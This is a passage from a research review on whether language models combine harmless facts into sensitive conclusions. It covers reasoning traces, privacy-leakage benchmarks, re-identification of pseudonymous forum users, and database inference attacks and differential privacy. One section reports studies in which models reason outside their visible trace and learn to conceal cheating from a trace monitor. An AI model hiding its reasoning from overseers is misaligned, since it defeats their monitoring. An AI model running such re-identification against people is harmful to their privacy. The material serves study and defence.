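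The same models did much better when they could look up each fact independently. When asked to add two numbers they had to recall, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When they also had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, a step that depended on the earlier result, their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%.

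This matters because many sensitive conclusions rest on clues that can be read in any order, as in the earlier arithmetic about job-hunters. Two-hop tests may therefore underestimate how much a model can infer about a person without writing anything down. Weighing evidence is a different task from adding numbers, but it doesn't need a long chain of steps either.

### The trace as a partial record

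How much a model needs its written steps depends partly on how hard the question is. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) examined how early two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, settled on their answers. The researchers interrupted the models partway through a trace and made them answer at once. They also used probes, small programs that predict a model's answer from the numbers inside it. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, both methods often revealed the final answer near the start of the trace, well before a reader could tell what it would be. On a harder set of graduate-level science questions, the probes and the readers of the trace became more accurate together as the trace went on, because the models needed the written steps to settle on an answer.

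Which questions are easy depends on the model. A 2023 model may have needed several written steps to link a lunch to a recruiter, but a model that can link three facts unaided may not need to write any steps.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) looked for reasoning by models that doesn't appear in their written output. Many of the 13 models they tested did better on simple artificial tasks, by up to 13 percentage points, when they inserted meaningless text before the answer. The text was the same for every question, so a reader could learn nothing from it. They didn't test whether such hidden reasoning could conceal misconduct in a realistic setting. They also cite several earlier studies in which models settled on an answer first and then wrote a justification that didn't describe how they had reached it.

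Traces can still be useful for monitoring. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended that developers read them for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that this method misses some cases and might stop working as models change. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models have difficulty controlling what they write in their traces, which is reassuring because it means they can't easily leave out the incriminating part. By November, OpenAI had found that some kinds of training can increase that control. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report from AISI's tests that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

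Reading traces to catch sensitive inferences will therefore work best on long chains of dependent steps, because a model still has to write those out. Short chains and side-by-side clues are easier to miss, and the expense report contains both.

Suppressing the trace is harder to justify. Deleting it afterwards protects the user from anyone who would have read it, but the model has already used those steps to choose its answer. Making the model answer immediately, as some privacy experiments do, would prevent the longer chains but make the model worse at its ordinary work. With an agent, it may not remove the written steps either. Even without writing any reasoning, an agent that searches the calendar, gets back "Jason M." and then searches the contacts for that name has put the bridge entity into its own text.

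A developer could instead train the model to keep certain conclusions out of its trace. Baherwani and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained models against a monitor that read their traces, and the models learned to conceal their cheating. Training a model never to mention job-hunting could go wrong in the same way. The word would disappear from the trace, but the manager might still get a report that implied job-hunting.

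## Whether more reasoning reveals more: the experiments

When the assistant in the expense-report example reasons step by step, it may infer that the employee is job-hunting and put that in the report. It may also go one step further, conclude that a manager shouldn't learn this from an expense report, and leave it out. Researchers have therefore predicted opposite effects from more reasoning. Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal*, suggest that reasoning helps a model connect harmless facts into sensitive conclusions, which should lead it to expose more. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, hold that a model must reason about its situation to determine what it may share, so they expect more reasoning to reduce exposure.

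Contextual integrity, a term from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, is the idea that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits its setting. For example, a patient's list of medicines may go to a doctor but not to a travel website.

Lan and colleagues first prompted models to think about these norms before deciding what to disclose. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes the prompt, which makes the model consider the context before the user's request. The researchers then added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, using only about 700 synthetic examples. They report that the trained models disclosed substantially less inappropriate information and did their tasks as well as before. The models also improved on PrivacyLens, an existing test of what assistants reveal when acting for a user. In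 *Context Reasoner* (2025), Hu, Li and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models to reason about privacy and safety rules.

This is good evidence that developers can train models to be discreet, but weaker evidence about reasoning itself, because the training rewarded discretion directly. PrivacyLens also mostly concerns secrets the assistant has already been given, and Qiao and colleagues don't count it among the tests that require combining facts.

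Models do seem to need help judging which personal details to share. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes GPT-5's results from a test of whether models share such details appropriately. Its violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompt five times. Prompts that stressed privacy led models to share everything or nothing. The researchers concluded that models need to reason about context, and that better prompts and larger models won't be enough.

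### Matching pseudonyms to people

The largest gains from a reasoning stage appear in a re-identification study by Lermen and colleagues. They collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. Software had to find each person's account among about 89,000. A search ranked the accounts by overall similarity to the profile. One language model selected the best match from a shortlist, or selected none, and another checked the match and rated its own confidence.

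Precision is the share of proposed matches that are right. Recall is the share of the 987 people whom the software matches correctly. Demanding more confidence before accepting a match usually raises precision and lowers recall.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | At 98% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search, then reasoning with low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
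| Search, then reasoning with high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the search alone correctly matched about 43 people. With the reasoning stage at high effort, the software matched about 445 and made four or five mistakes.

This tenfold gain can't be attributed entirely to written reasoning steps. The search compared numerical summaries of the profiles, whereas the added stage let a language model read the details, so the comparison mixes the effect of reading with the effect of reasoning. The search was also bad at identifying which of its matches were most likely to be correct, which lowered its recall most at 99% precision. At 90% precision, the added stage only doubled recall.

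The comparison between low and high effort is cleaner, because only the amount of reasoning changed. The effort setting applied to the model that checked the pick, so more effort could help it tell good matches from bad ones but couldn't find anyone the earlier stages had missed. That probably explains why more effort made no difference at 90% precision, which allowed about 60 wrong matches. At 99%, which allowed only a handful, high effort raised the number of correct matches from about 355 to 445.

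On film forums, the software linked more users' accounts with extra reasoning effort, at both 90% and 99% precision. Lermen and colleagues studied 9,781 Reddit users who had posted both in a large film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. They treated each person's posts in the two places as separate accounts and gave the software only the film reviews. At 90% precision, high effort linked 8.5% of the users and low effort 5.2%. At 99%, high effort linked 2.8% and low effort 1.4%.

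The film test also resembles aggregation more than the LinkedIn test does. One unusual job at a small company may be enough to identify a LinkedIn user, but an opinion about one film rarely identifies anybody. At 90% precision, the software linked 3.1% of the people who had mentioned a single film in both places, compared with 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Some of that difference may arise because people who discuss ten films probably also write more about each.

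In a third test, Lermen and colleagues split 5,000 Reddit users' comments into older and newer halves, with a one-year gap between them, and hid the newer halves among 10,000 profiles. The full method linked the two halves for about a third of the users at 99% precision, roughly twice as many as the search alone.

The researchers also asked agents with web access to name the people behind profiles. The agents correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users and wrongly named 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. On partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published, the agent named 11 of the 33 people it looked for, and the researchers judged 9 of the names correct. Those interviews were the only material in the study where someone had really tried to hide people's identities. But the researchers didn't repeat the search with less reasoning, so it provides little evidence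 of what reasoning adds.

### Who is easy to find

People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile evidently don't mind being identified with it, and they may write more freely than someone with a reason to hide. Two halves of one Reddit account are also more alike than a person's official and secret accounts. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may therefore be too high. This affects the comparison between low and high effort less, since both were tested on the same people, but the gain from high effort could still be different for careful people.

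They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over better to ordinary accounts. That is plausible, but precision also depends on how many people have an account to find, and in the main tests everybody did. If few people had one, wrong matches could outnumber right ones, as they did at the firm that investigated all its staff. Lermen and colleagues simulated this problem with the Reddit histories. Even when only one person in 10,000 had a match, software that accepted only its highest-confidence matches could link about 9% of the people who had one, at 90% precision.

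The models may also have read some of these posts in training. Lermen and colleagues argue that memory alone can't explain why more reasoning effort helped. This is partly convincing, but a model could also use extra steps to recall something it had read.

### Traits from voices and surveys

More reasoning doesn't help every model infer more. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that accept audio on about 22,000 recordings, many from public lectures. The models had to infer the speaker's age, sex, accent, weight, health, education, income or social class. Models given only transcripts did worse than random guessing, so the words themselves were little help.

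When Wang and colleagues told the models to reason step by step, Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy rose by 22.1 percentage points on accent, to about four and a half times its previous level, and by 10.8 points on income and 7.0 on education. But Kimi-Audio's accuracy fell by 13.7 points on income, and Qwen2.5-Omni's fell by 23.5 on weight. The researchers suspect that reasoning led the weaker models to abandon correct initial answers. A voice may offer little that can be reasoned about in words, and a model required to give reasons may make them up.

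In this test, a model that refuses to answer gets no credit, even if it could have inferred the answer. GPT-4o-Audio declined every question about weight and therefore scored zero on that attribute. Wang and colleagues report refusals separately, which helps distinguish refusal from an inability to infer the answer. They didn't establish whether a single feature of a voice was enough for each answer, so the results concern attribute inference in general and not only compositional inference.

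*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) tested how well models could predict individual people's survey answers from other facts about them. This task is closer to combining clues, though one fact might still be enough to predict some answers. Reasoning raised the correlation between predicted and real answers by 0.073 for Qwen 3 and 0.036 for Gemma 4, and made no clear difference for Ministral 3. Qwen 3's best result with reasoning was 0.590, up from 0.504 without it. The gains are useful but modest, and Qwen 3 took 21 times as long per prediction with reasoning.

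### Tasks built to require combination

Qiao and colleagues designed their test, TOP-Bench, so that no single source would reveal the secret. They built each of its 1,000 synthetic cases backwards, starting with a sensitive conclusion. They split the conclusion into two to five fragments and put each fragment in a record that also held something the task required. Then they added irrelevant records to bring the total to six, and wrote an innocent request last. The model being tested sees the request and a description of each source, chooses which sources to open, and writes its answer from what it finds.

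They checked each of the three conditions in their definition. For sensitivity, the conclusion had to match one of 356 kinds of protected information they had drawn from laws, regulations and policies. To check that no single record was enough, they had a language model judge each essential record alone, and they screened the irrelevant records. To check that the combination was enough, the model judged all the essential records together. They also confirmed that an assistant could finish the task without revealing the conclusion.

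In one case, an assistant has to check whether an anonymised record and an identity check belong to the same background review. GPT-5.4 reported only that they matched. Qwen3-32B opened the same two sources and reported the match, but added that a code in the record indicated custody and a court outcome, although nobody had asked what the code meant.

Some cases are less convincing. In one, a record contains a code and another record contains the key, so the model only has to look up the code. That satisfies the three conditions, but it is unlike weighing a lunch, a contact card and a search to decide whether someone is job-hunting. In another, the sensitive conclusion is that a record of network traffic contains addressing signals, and it is hard to see whom that would hurt. However, Qiao and colleagues had a model rate how serious each disclosure would be, and the 59 cases rated most serious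 had a leakage rate of 87.9%, about the same as the rest.

The leakage rate is the share of answers that state or clearly imply the conclusion. With reasoning switched off, six models completed 98.0% of the tasks and had an average leakage rate of 88.6%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, at 86.4%. Human reviewers checked a sample and agreed with about 90% of the automated judgments on completion and leakage. The rate stayed above 80% when the researchers removed the irrelevant records, let the models open sources one at a time, or looked only at the cases that shared the fewest telling words with the conclusion.

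Models therefore leaked many compositional conclusions without a separate reasoning trace. They could still write some steps in the answer itself, and most cases needed only a few facts already in the prompt, which newer models can often connect unaided.

Leakage rose from 78.7% when the conclusion had two pieces to 90.9% with three, 91.4% with four and 93.4% with five. If connecting the pieces were the main obstacle, leakage should have fallen. But each extra piece came in a record that the task also required, so the model had to discuss more of the sensitive material to do its job. An answer that only repeats all the pieces could count as clearly implying the conclusion, even if the model never drew it. Qiao and colleagues caution that their checks don't establish that a model reconstructed the conclusion internally.

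They then switched reasoning on for four of the models and changed nothing else.

| Model | Answers that leaked, reasoning off | Answers that leaked, reasoning on | Traces that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 90.0% | 82.7% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.6% | 79.3% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.4% | 80.8% | 67.7% |
| Average | 89.4% | 81.4% | 82.4% |

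All four models revealed less private information in their answers and completed as many tasks as before. Instructions to protect privacy also worked better with reasoning on. This supports Lan and colleagues' position, but the models still leaked a great deal.

Traces and answers didn't always leak in the same cases. Of the 4,000 pairs, 2,855 leaked in both the trace and the answer, 440 only in the trace, 402 only in the answer and 303 in neither. When a trace contained the conclusion, the model kept it out of the answer only 13% of the time. Monitoring only the traces would have missed the 402 leaks that appeared only in the answer, which made up 57% of the cases where the trace didn't leak.

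Counting both places, the conclusion appeared in 92% of cases with reasoning on and in 89% of answers with reasoning off. The difference is small, and a longer text gives a model more opportunities to mention something. The test was also limited because the rate without reasoning was already so high that even a large improvement in the models' ability to connect facts could hardly have raised it.

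### Longer traces, more cautious answers

Green and colleagues varied how long models reasoned about private details they had already been given. They wrote 20 synthetic profiles with 26 details each, such as age and health conditions, and asked models whether to share a given detail in situations such as booking a restaurant or a doctor's appointment. The models only had to judge whether the detail belonged in that setting, not infer anything about the person.

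In the main experiment on length, the researchers made three models reason for a fixed number of tokens. Increasing that number from 175 to 1,050 made the answers more private by 9.85 percentage points on average, but it also made the models 12.35 points more likely to write at least one private detail in the reasoning trace.

Two of the three models also shared fewer of the details they should have shared, by 7.8 and 3.5 points, while the third hardly changed. The models therefore weren't simply getting better at judging what was appropriate. A model that tells a restaurant nothing protects the customer's health records but may also fail to give a name for the booking.

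The method may have encouraged this caution. Whenever a model was about to stop reasoning early, the researchers inserted words such as "But, wait" to keep it going. Those words can lead a model to reconsider its latest decision, which in this test was often to share something. Longer reasoning without the inserted words might have a different effect.

Green and colleagues also compared ordinary models with versions trained to reason, with mixed results. On the questions about profiles, four reasoning models built from Qwen 2.5 32B protected privacy less well than the original, one of them by 27 points. Training a model to reason changes more than the length of its traces, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning either.

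They read 100 traces that had leaked private details and classified the reasons. In 74.8% of cases the model had simply repeated one detail, and in another 16.5% it had repeated several. A model asked about somebody's age tended to write the age before deciding whether to share it. In answers, the most common reason for leaks, at 39.8% of cases, was that the model had misunderstood what the task or the setting called for. Explicitly telling the models to use placeholders in the trace hardly helped, since most models used them less than 1% of the time.

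Otroshi Shahreza found the same difference between answers and traces when models had to protect confidential records. Turning reasoning on cut leaks in Qwen3 8B's answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies exposed protected information in either the answer or the trace. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked records in its answers, but half of its replies exposed them when traces were included.

### Not naming a secret and not implying it

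A model may avoid naming a sensitive trait and still give a reader enough clues to guess it. Huang and colleagues tested this with GPT-6.1-Sol, which wrote messages on a user's behalf at three levels of reasoning effort. Given an ordinary instruction to be helpful, the model named the user's sensitive trait in 18.1% of cases at low effort, 10.3% at medium and 4.9% at high. A second model, which played the recipient and had one guess, could infer the trait in 42.2%, 35.8% and 35.4% of cases respectively, not counting lucky guesses.

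Between medium and high effort, the assistant became half as likely to name the trait, but the recipient could still infer it almost as often. When the researchers added an instruction to protect privacy, the assistant never named the trait at any effort level, and the recipient's success rate fell from 24.8% to 21.0%, then rose to 23.9%.

The assistant usually did not need to infer the trait, since 24 of the 30 sensitive records named it. When the researchers removed the trait names and kept the other facts, the recipient's success rate under the privacy instruction barely changed, from 21.0% to 20.6%. The assistant may have inferred the trait from the remaining facts, or it may just have passed on needs that came with it, such as cold storage for medicine. In either case, the recipient can infer the trait.

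### When the instructions reverse the effect

Suleymanov and colleagues' result best fits the view that reasoning exposes more. Qwen3-8B gave a sensitive answer to 84% of their questions with thinking mode on and 74% with it off. They attribute the difference to the model connecting harmless public facts, citing the mosaic theory.

That explanation is only a hypothesis. The questions came from fact-checking sites, and many rested on false claims. An answer counted as sensitive if it revealed a private trait, harmed someone's reputation or repeated dangerous misinformation. One question asked why New York City uses unsafe pesticides. An answer that accepted this premise and tried to justify it would count as sensitive even though it revealed nothing about anyone's private life. A model that reasons longer may produce a better justification, which would raise the score without combining any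 facts about a person.

Suleymanov and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which one model criticises a draft and another rewrites it. With the safeguard, thinking mode reduced sensitive answers from 47% to 42% and raised the usefulness score for answers from 4.03 to 4.61 out of 10. They infer that reasoning strengthens whatever the instructions ask for. A model told only to be helpful reveals more when it reasons, while a model also told to protect people finds safer wording. This explanation is attractive and agrees with TOP-Bench, where privacy instructions worked better with reasoning on. But they compared the two modes on only one small model, and the difference under the safeguard was only five percentage points.

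### Inferring, disclosing and writing it down

Much of the apparent conflict disappears if we separate how often a model infers a conclusion from how often it then discloses it. Let *A* be the share of cases in which the model reaches the conclusion, and *D* the share of those cases in which it includes the conclusion in its answer. The leakage rate is then *A* × *D*, ignoring answers that reveal a conclusion the model never reached.

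Suppose a model without reasoning reaches the sensitive conclusion in 60% of cases and discloses it in 90% of those, so it leaks the conclusion in 54% of all cases. With reasoning, it reaches the conclusion in 90% of cases but discloses it in only 60% of those, which is also 54% of all cases. A researcher who read only the answers would conclude that reasoning had no effect, although it made the model much more likely to reach the conclusion and much less likely to disclose it after reaching it. If the model wrote the conclusion in its reasoning trace whenever it reached it, anyone with access to the traces could find it in 90% of cases.

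The experiments vary different parts of this product. Lermen and colleagues told the software to name a match, so they measured *A*, which rose. Green and colleagues put the secret in the prompt, so *A* was practically 100% and only *D* could change. *D* fell as the traces grew longer. In TOP-Bench both could change, but *A* may already have been near its maximum, in which case *D* accounted for most of the difference. HearSay measured *A* mixed with refusals. Suleymanov and colleagues' score mixes *A* and *D* with a model's tendency to accept false claims.

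So the two positions are compatible. Reasoning tends to improve inference in capable models, especially on hard cases, and to make models more careful about what they state. Which effect is larger depends on how hard the inference is, what the model has learned about privacy and what its instructions say. For an easy inference, such as one drawn from a lunch with a recruiter whose card is in the contacts, reasoning may mostly help protect privacy, because the model would have made the connection anyway. The risk is greater when a model can connect the facts only by working through them, but TOP-Bench contains too few such cases to measure it.

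Researchers should count sensitive details in the reasoning trace separately from those in the final output, because an expense report that omits them may not protect an employee if the employer also keeps the assistant's traces.

### An experiment that would separate them

To find out whether reasoning itself helps a model assemble secrets, researchers would need three versions of each case. In the scattered version, the conclusion follows only from several records together. In the stated version, one record gives the conclusion outright. In the incomplete version, a harmless fact of the same length replaces one essential fact. Researchers would run every version with and without reasoning, keeping everything else the same, including the task and the model.

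The stated version measures how willing the model is to disclose the conclusion, because it has nothing to infer. The incomplete version measures how often the model guesses the conclusion, or a judge reports seeing it, without enough evidence. Some invented results show how the comparison would work.

| Version of the case | Answers that leak, reasoning off | Answers that leak, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
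| Conclusion stated outright | 90% | 70% |
| Conclusion scattered | 60% | 65% |
| One piece missing | 5% | 5% |

Reasoning made the model much better at connecting the pieces, although leakage in the scattered cases rose by only 5 points. The model had also become more discreet, which hid most of the improvement. After subtracting the 5% of guesses, without reasoning the scattered version leaked 65% as often as the stated version (55 ÷ 85), and with reasoning it leaked 92% as often (60 ÷ 65).

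This calculation assumes that a model is as likely to disclose something it inferred as something it read. But a model may treat a diagnosis in a medical record as confidential and its own guess about the same illness as a helpful observation. The researchers should therefore also ask the model, in a separate run, what follows from the records, and score its answer for accuracy. That would measure its ability to draw the inference without depending on what it includes in a report.

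Switching reasoning on also gives the model more computation before it answers. Baherwani and colleagues found that some models do better when they insert meaningless text, so some runs should replace the reasoning trace with filler of the same length. If models do better with real steps than with filler, the content of the steps matters. Researchers who want to vary the trace's length should avoid phrases like "But, wait", which may themselves make a model more cautious.

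A separate reader should then try to infer the secret from each answer, as in Huang and colleagues' test, and from each reasoning trace. The cases should range from two obvious clues to several weak ones and include some that the model fails without reasoning. Otherwise the experiment would have the same ceiling as TOP-Bench and would barely show even a large improvement in the model's ability to find secrets.

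## Whether checking outputs one at a time can work

Suppose the ten people in a team earn $1,240,000 a year in total, and the nine who aren't the manager earn $1,090,000. Neither total reveals anyone's salary, but subtracting the second from the first shows that the manager earns $150,000.

A per-output filter, which allows or blocks each output on its own, can't handle this pair of totals. It keeps no record of earlier answers, so it treats the second total the same way whether or not the questioner already has the first. If it allows both, anyone who asks for both learns the manager's salary. If it blocks one, nobody can have that total, including an accountant who needs it for a budget and has never seen the other. The company wants to give each person either total but not both, so it has to track who has received what.

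Database researchers had noticed this gap by 1979, when *Secure Databases* objected that even sophisticated access controls "have no notion of a history of information already given out".

### Removing a piece of every set

A per-output filter can still be safe if it permanently blocks at least one output from every set that would reveal a secret, because then nobody can complete such a set. The number of outputs it must block depends on how many sets there are and how much they overlap. If a hundred sets all contain the same output, blocking that output is enough, but a hundred pairs with no outputs in common require blocking a hundred outputs.

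The team of ten shows how quickly the number of blocked totals can grow. There are 1,023 possible totals, one for each group of one to ten people. To protect all ten salaries, the company could divide the team into two halves of five and release a total only if the group includes the same number of people from each half. Nobody could then calculate a salary from the released totals alone, because raising every salary in one half by $1,000 and cutting every salary in the other by $1,000 would leave those totals unchanged. This rule allows 251 totals and blocks the other 772, including the total for everyone except the manager.

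Even so, it protects the manager only from outsiders. If the manager is in the other half, an employee who earns $110,000 can ask for their combined pay, which is $260,000, and subtract her own. She needs one more question if the manager is in her half. To protect the manager from colleagues too, a rule has to account for what each of them already knows.

With text, nobody can list in advance every set of facts that would be revealing when combined. *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk* (Rollings and Oard, 2025) describes a 1987 message from William Cockell to Colin Powell that the American government released twice, with different parts blacked out. One version mentioned a discussion of restructuring Egypt's debt. The other hid the references to Egypt but left in a question about whether two American aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean were nuclear-powered. A couple of years earlier,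 *The Washington Post* had reported that Egypt had let a nuclear-powered American ship through the Suez Canal for the first time. Together, these sources show that the message discussed how debt relief might help to get nuclear ships through the canal. Each set of deletions might have been adequate if the other version had not existed.

Rollings and Oard then measured how often withholding one sentence prevents an inference. They took 4,000 questions that each require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, and treated the answers as secrets. A model received ten paragraphs, nine of which counted as public. The tenth was under review and contained one of the necessary facts. They deleted each of its sentences in turn and checked whether the model could still answer.

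The strongest system, Beam Retriever, inferred 2,722 of the 4,000 secrets. Withholding the right sentence could have protected only 639 of them, or 23%, because no single deletion stopped the system from inferring the other 2,083. Sometimes the other paragraphs were enough to infer the secret, or two sentences in the reviewed paragraph each supplied the missing fact. A model may also have known the answer from training. Deleting several sentences might have protected more secrets, but it would also have withheld more harmless text.

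The right sentence to withhold also depends on which model makes the inference. The deletions that worked best in tests on GPT-4o gave only 45% of the possible protection against Beam Retriever. Deleting a sentence because it contained the answer, roughly what a keyword filter does, gave 34%. A reviewer who tests a document against one model may therefore learn little about how safe it is against another.

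In a second experiment, Rollings and Oard used a network of facts about films, people and places, and chose 150 of the facts at random as secrets. All three of their models could infer 21 of these from the public part of the network alone. A reviewer couldn't protect those 21 by withholding new facts, because the facts needed to infer them were already public.

### What happened when databases tried it

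Statistical agencies want to publish facts about groups without exposing any individual. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that questioners can almost always get around a safeguard that refuses questions about very small groups.

One example is a database of twelve employees at an imaginary college, where Dodd is the only woman who is a computer science professor. The system refuses questions about fewer than two people. It also refuses questions about more than ten, since subtracting the total for eleven people from the total for all twelve would reveal the twelfth salary. But it will report that the five women earn $90,000 in total, and that the four women who aren't computer science professors earn $75,000. Subtracting the second total from the first shows that Dodd earns $15,000.

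That calculation works only for Dodd. Denning and colleagues also described a general tracker, which is any group of moderate size that a questioner can use to find out anyone's data. The seven men are one such group. They earn $104,000 and the women earn $90,000, so the whole staff earns $194,000. Dodd and all the men together earn $119,000, and Dodd and all the women earn $90,000, because she is one of them. Adding those last two totals counts Dodd twice and everyone else once, so the sum of $209,000 exceeds the staff total by her salary.

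The researchers found that almost all databases have a general tracker, which is usually easy to find. Even a limit on group size strict enough to make the database useless for statistics wouldn't make it secure.

Another safeguard is to make every answer slightly wrong. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors aren't enough if the questioner can collect many answers. Suppose each person in a database has a secret yes or no, and the system gives the number of yeses in any chosen group, with an error of at most *E*. A questioner who has the answers for every group looks for any list of yeses and noes that fits them all to within *E*.

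Some people may be marked "no" on this list when the truth is "yes". The true count of "yes" answers in that group is the group's full size, while the count from the list is zero. Both counts are within *E* of the same published answer, so the group can't contain more than 2*E* people. By the same reasoning, at most 2*E* people are wrongly marked "yes", so the list is wrong about at most 4*E* people in all. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 100, the observer gets at least 9,600 of them right.

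Asking about every possible group drawn from 10,000 people is infeasible, but Dinur and Nissim also proved that far fewer questions, chosen at random, recover almost the whole database if the errors stay well below the square root of the number of people. The number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of people. For 10,000 people the square root is 100, so an error of 20 may hide any one person in a single answer, but the answers together still reveal almost the whole database.

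A system could instead keep a record of its answers and refuse only the one that would complete a revealing set, but the refusal can also reveal the secret. Suppose the system has reported that the highest salary among Ann, Bob and Carol is $150,000, and is then asked for the highest between Ann and Bob. If that is also $150,000, the system can answer, because the questioner won't know which of them earns it. If it is lower, the answer would show that Carol earns $150,000, so the system refuses. A questioner who understands this rule learns Carol's salary from the refusal.

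In 2005, Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy in which the system decides whether to refuse a question without looking at the true answer. It refuses if any answer that is still possible would reveal a secret. The questioner could have predicted the refusal and so learns nothing from it, but the system also refuses many questions whose true answers would have been harmless. Similarly, the FBI refuses requests for search records even where it has nothing to hide.

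All these safeguards concern what somebody can work out from the database. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius set a more ambitious standard, under which a disclosure has occurred if published statistics let anyone determine a person's record more accurately than they could have without those statistics (quoted in Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2024, *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?*).

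Cynthia Dwork proved in 2006 that no useful publication can meet such a standard for every possible reader, because some readers have outside knowledge. Suppose a reader knows that Eve, who works for another company, earns $10,000 more than the average member of the team. That reader can work out from the published average of $124,000 that Eve earns $134,000. The team's records contain nothing about Eve, so no filter could have found her salary in them. Any informative publication would disclose something about somebody to a reader who knew the right outside fact. The café's opening time raised the same difficulty for the mosaic theory.

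### A budget for answers

Dwork and others therefore proposed a more limited guarantee, called differential privacy. *Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018) explains it as a guarantee that observers will draw essentially the same conclusions about a person whether or not the analysis includes that person's data. In one common mathematical form, changing one person's record can change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where *e* is about 2.718 and the data holder chooses ε (epsilon). A smaller ε means more privacy and less accuracy.

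Software keeps the promise by adding random noise to its answers. In an example from Nissim and colleagues, 5,603 of 10,000 students have good grades, but the system might report 5,521 the first time somebody asks and 5,586 the second. Somebody who asked a hundred times could average the answers and cancel most of the noise. The promise therefore includes a composition rule, which adds up the ε values of separate answers about the same people.

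Fifty answers at ε = 0.1 each add up to ε = 5. In the job-hunting example's terms, *e*^ε is the largest likelihood ratio the answers can together provide. The limits below are for an observer who starts out 2% sure of something about a person.

| Answers at ε = 0.1 | Total ε | Odds rise by at most | A 2% belief rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 times | 2.2% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 times | 5.3% |
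| 20 | 2 | 7.4 times | 13% |
| 50 | 5 | 148 times | 75% |

These are worst cases, and they assume that other people's records reveal nothing about this person. Fifty real answers might reveal far less. More refined rules also give somewhat lower totals for long series of answers, but they allow a tiny chance that the privacy guarantee fails. Even so, a filter that allowed any answer with an ε of 0.1 or less would approve all fifty, although together they could turn a faint suspicion into a fairly confident belief. Nissim and colleagues suggest keeping ε between about 0.001 and 1. A data holder who set a privacy budget, or limit on the total ε, of 1 would have to keep a running total and stop after ten answers at 0.1 each.

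Differential privacy doesn't protect everything people might want to keep private. Nissim and colleagues imagine that Ellen knows her friend John drinks several glasses of red wine with dinner. She reads about a study linking red wine to a certain cancer and concludes that he is at higher risk. She could have concluded this even if John had never taken part in the study, so it isn't a breach under differential privacy.

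Nobody has a comparable budget for the ordinary messages a language model writes. To choose the right amount of noise, the data holder has to know how much one record can change the answer, which is easy to work out for a total. If no salary exceeds $200,000, changing one salary can't move the total by more than $200,000, and with ε at 0.1 the standard method adds noise with an average size of $2 million. That is about 0.02% of the total for a company whose 100,000 employees earn $12.4 billion, but more than the entire total for the team of ten.

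An assistant that writes on behalf of one person is in a worse position than the team because its message has to depend on that person's record. If a hotel request had to be about equally likely whether or not the guest had diabetes, it couldn't usefully ask for a refrigerator. Suleymanov and colleagues note that some tools apply differential privacy when rewriting text, but that the noise often makes the result disjointed. Even if the privacy loss from every sentence were known, somebody would have to track the total across all the systems a questioner could consult. The three systems that answered questions about John's purchases and insurance had no shared total.

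Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* that, for language models in general, safety requires limiting what a set of answers reveals together, and that any such limit makes the model less useful.

### When one output states the conclusion

The salary example is arguably the hardest case for filters, because no output contains the manager's salary. When a model combines the records itself and writes down the result, as in the expense report, one output contains the secret, and a filter can detect it without knowing which records led to it.

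The best evidence for this defence comes from *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studies assistants that store notes from earlier conversations. In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. In a third, the user comes across a directory showing that the code means counselling at a particular clinic. When the user later asks for a packing list, the assistant may mention the counselling, although the list doesn't require it.

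Yang and colleagues built 288 synthetic cases in which no single session revealed the secret. They used three language models to confirm this, so a check on each session as the assistant stored it would have found nothing to block. They counted a secret as disclosed if at least two of three answers gave the service, the place and the date, and linked them to the right person. Across six memory systems, the assistant disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases.

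In a further test, a second model filtered the answers from two of the memory systems. It read each answer along with a description of what information the task permitted, and could approve the answer, delete parts of it or block it. Disclosures fell from 13.9% to zero with one system and from 11.1% to 0.3%, a single case, with the other. Instructing the assistant to protect privacy had reduced them only to 13.2% and 5.9%. The filter also raised the share of tasks completed, from 20.1% to 27.8% and from 18.1% to 28.1%, mainly because some tasks counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal details.

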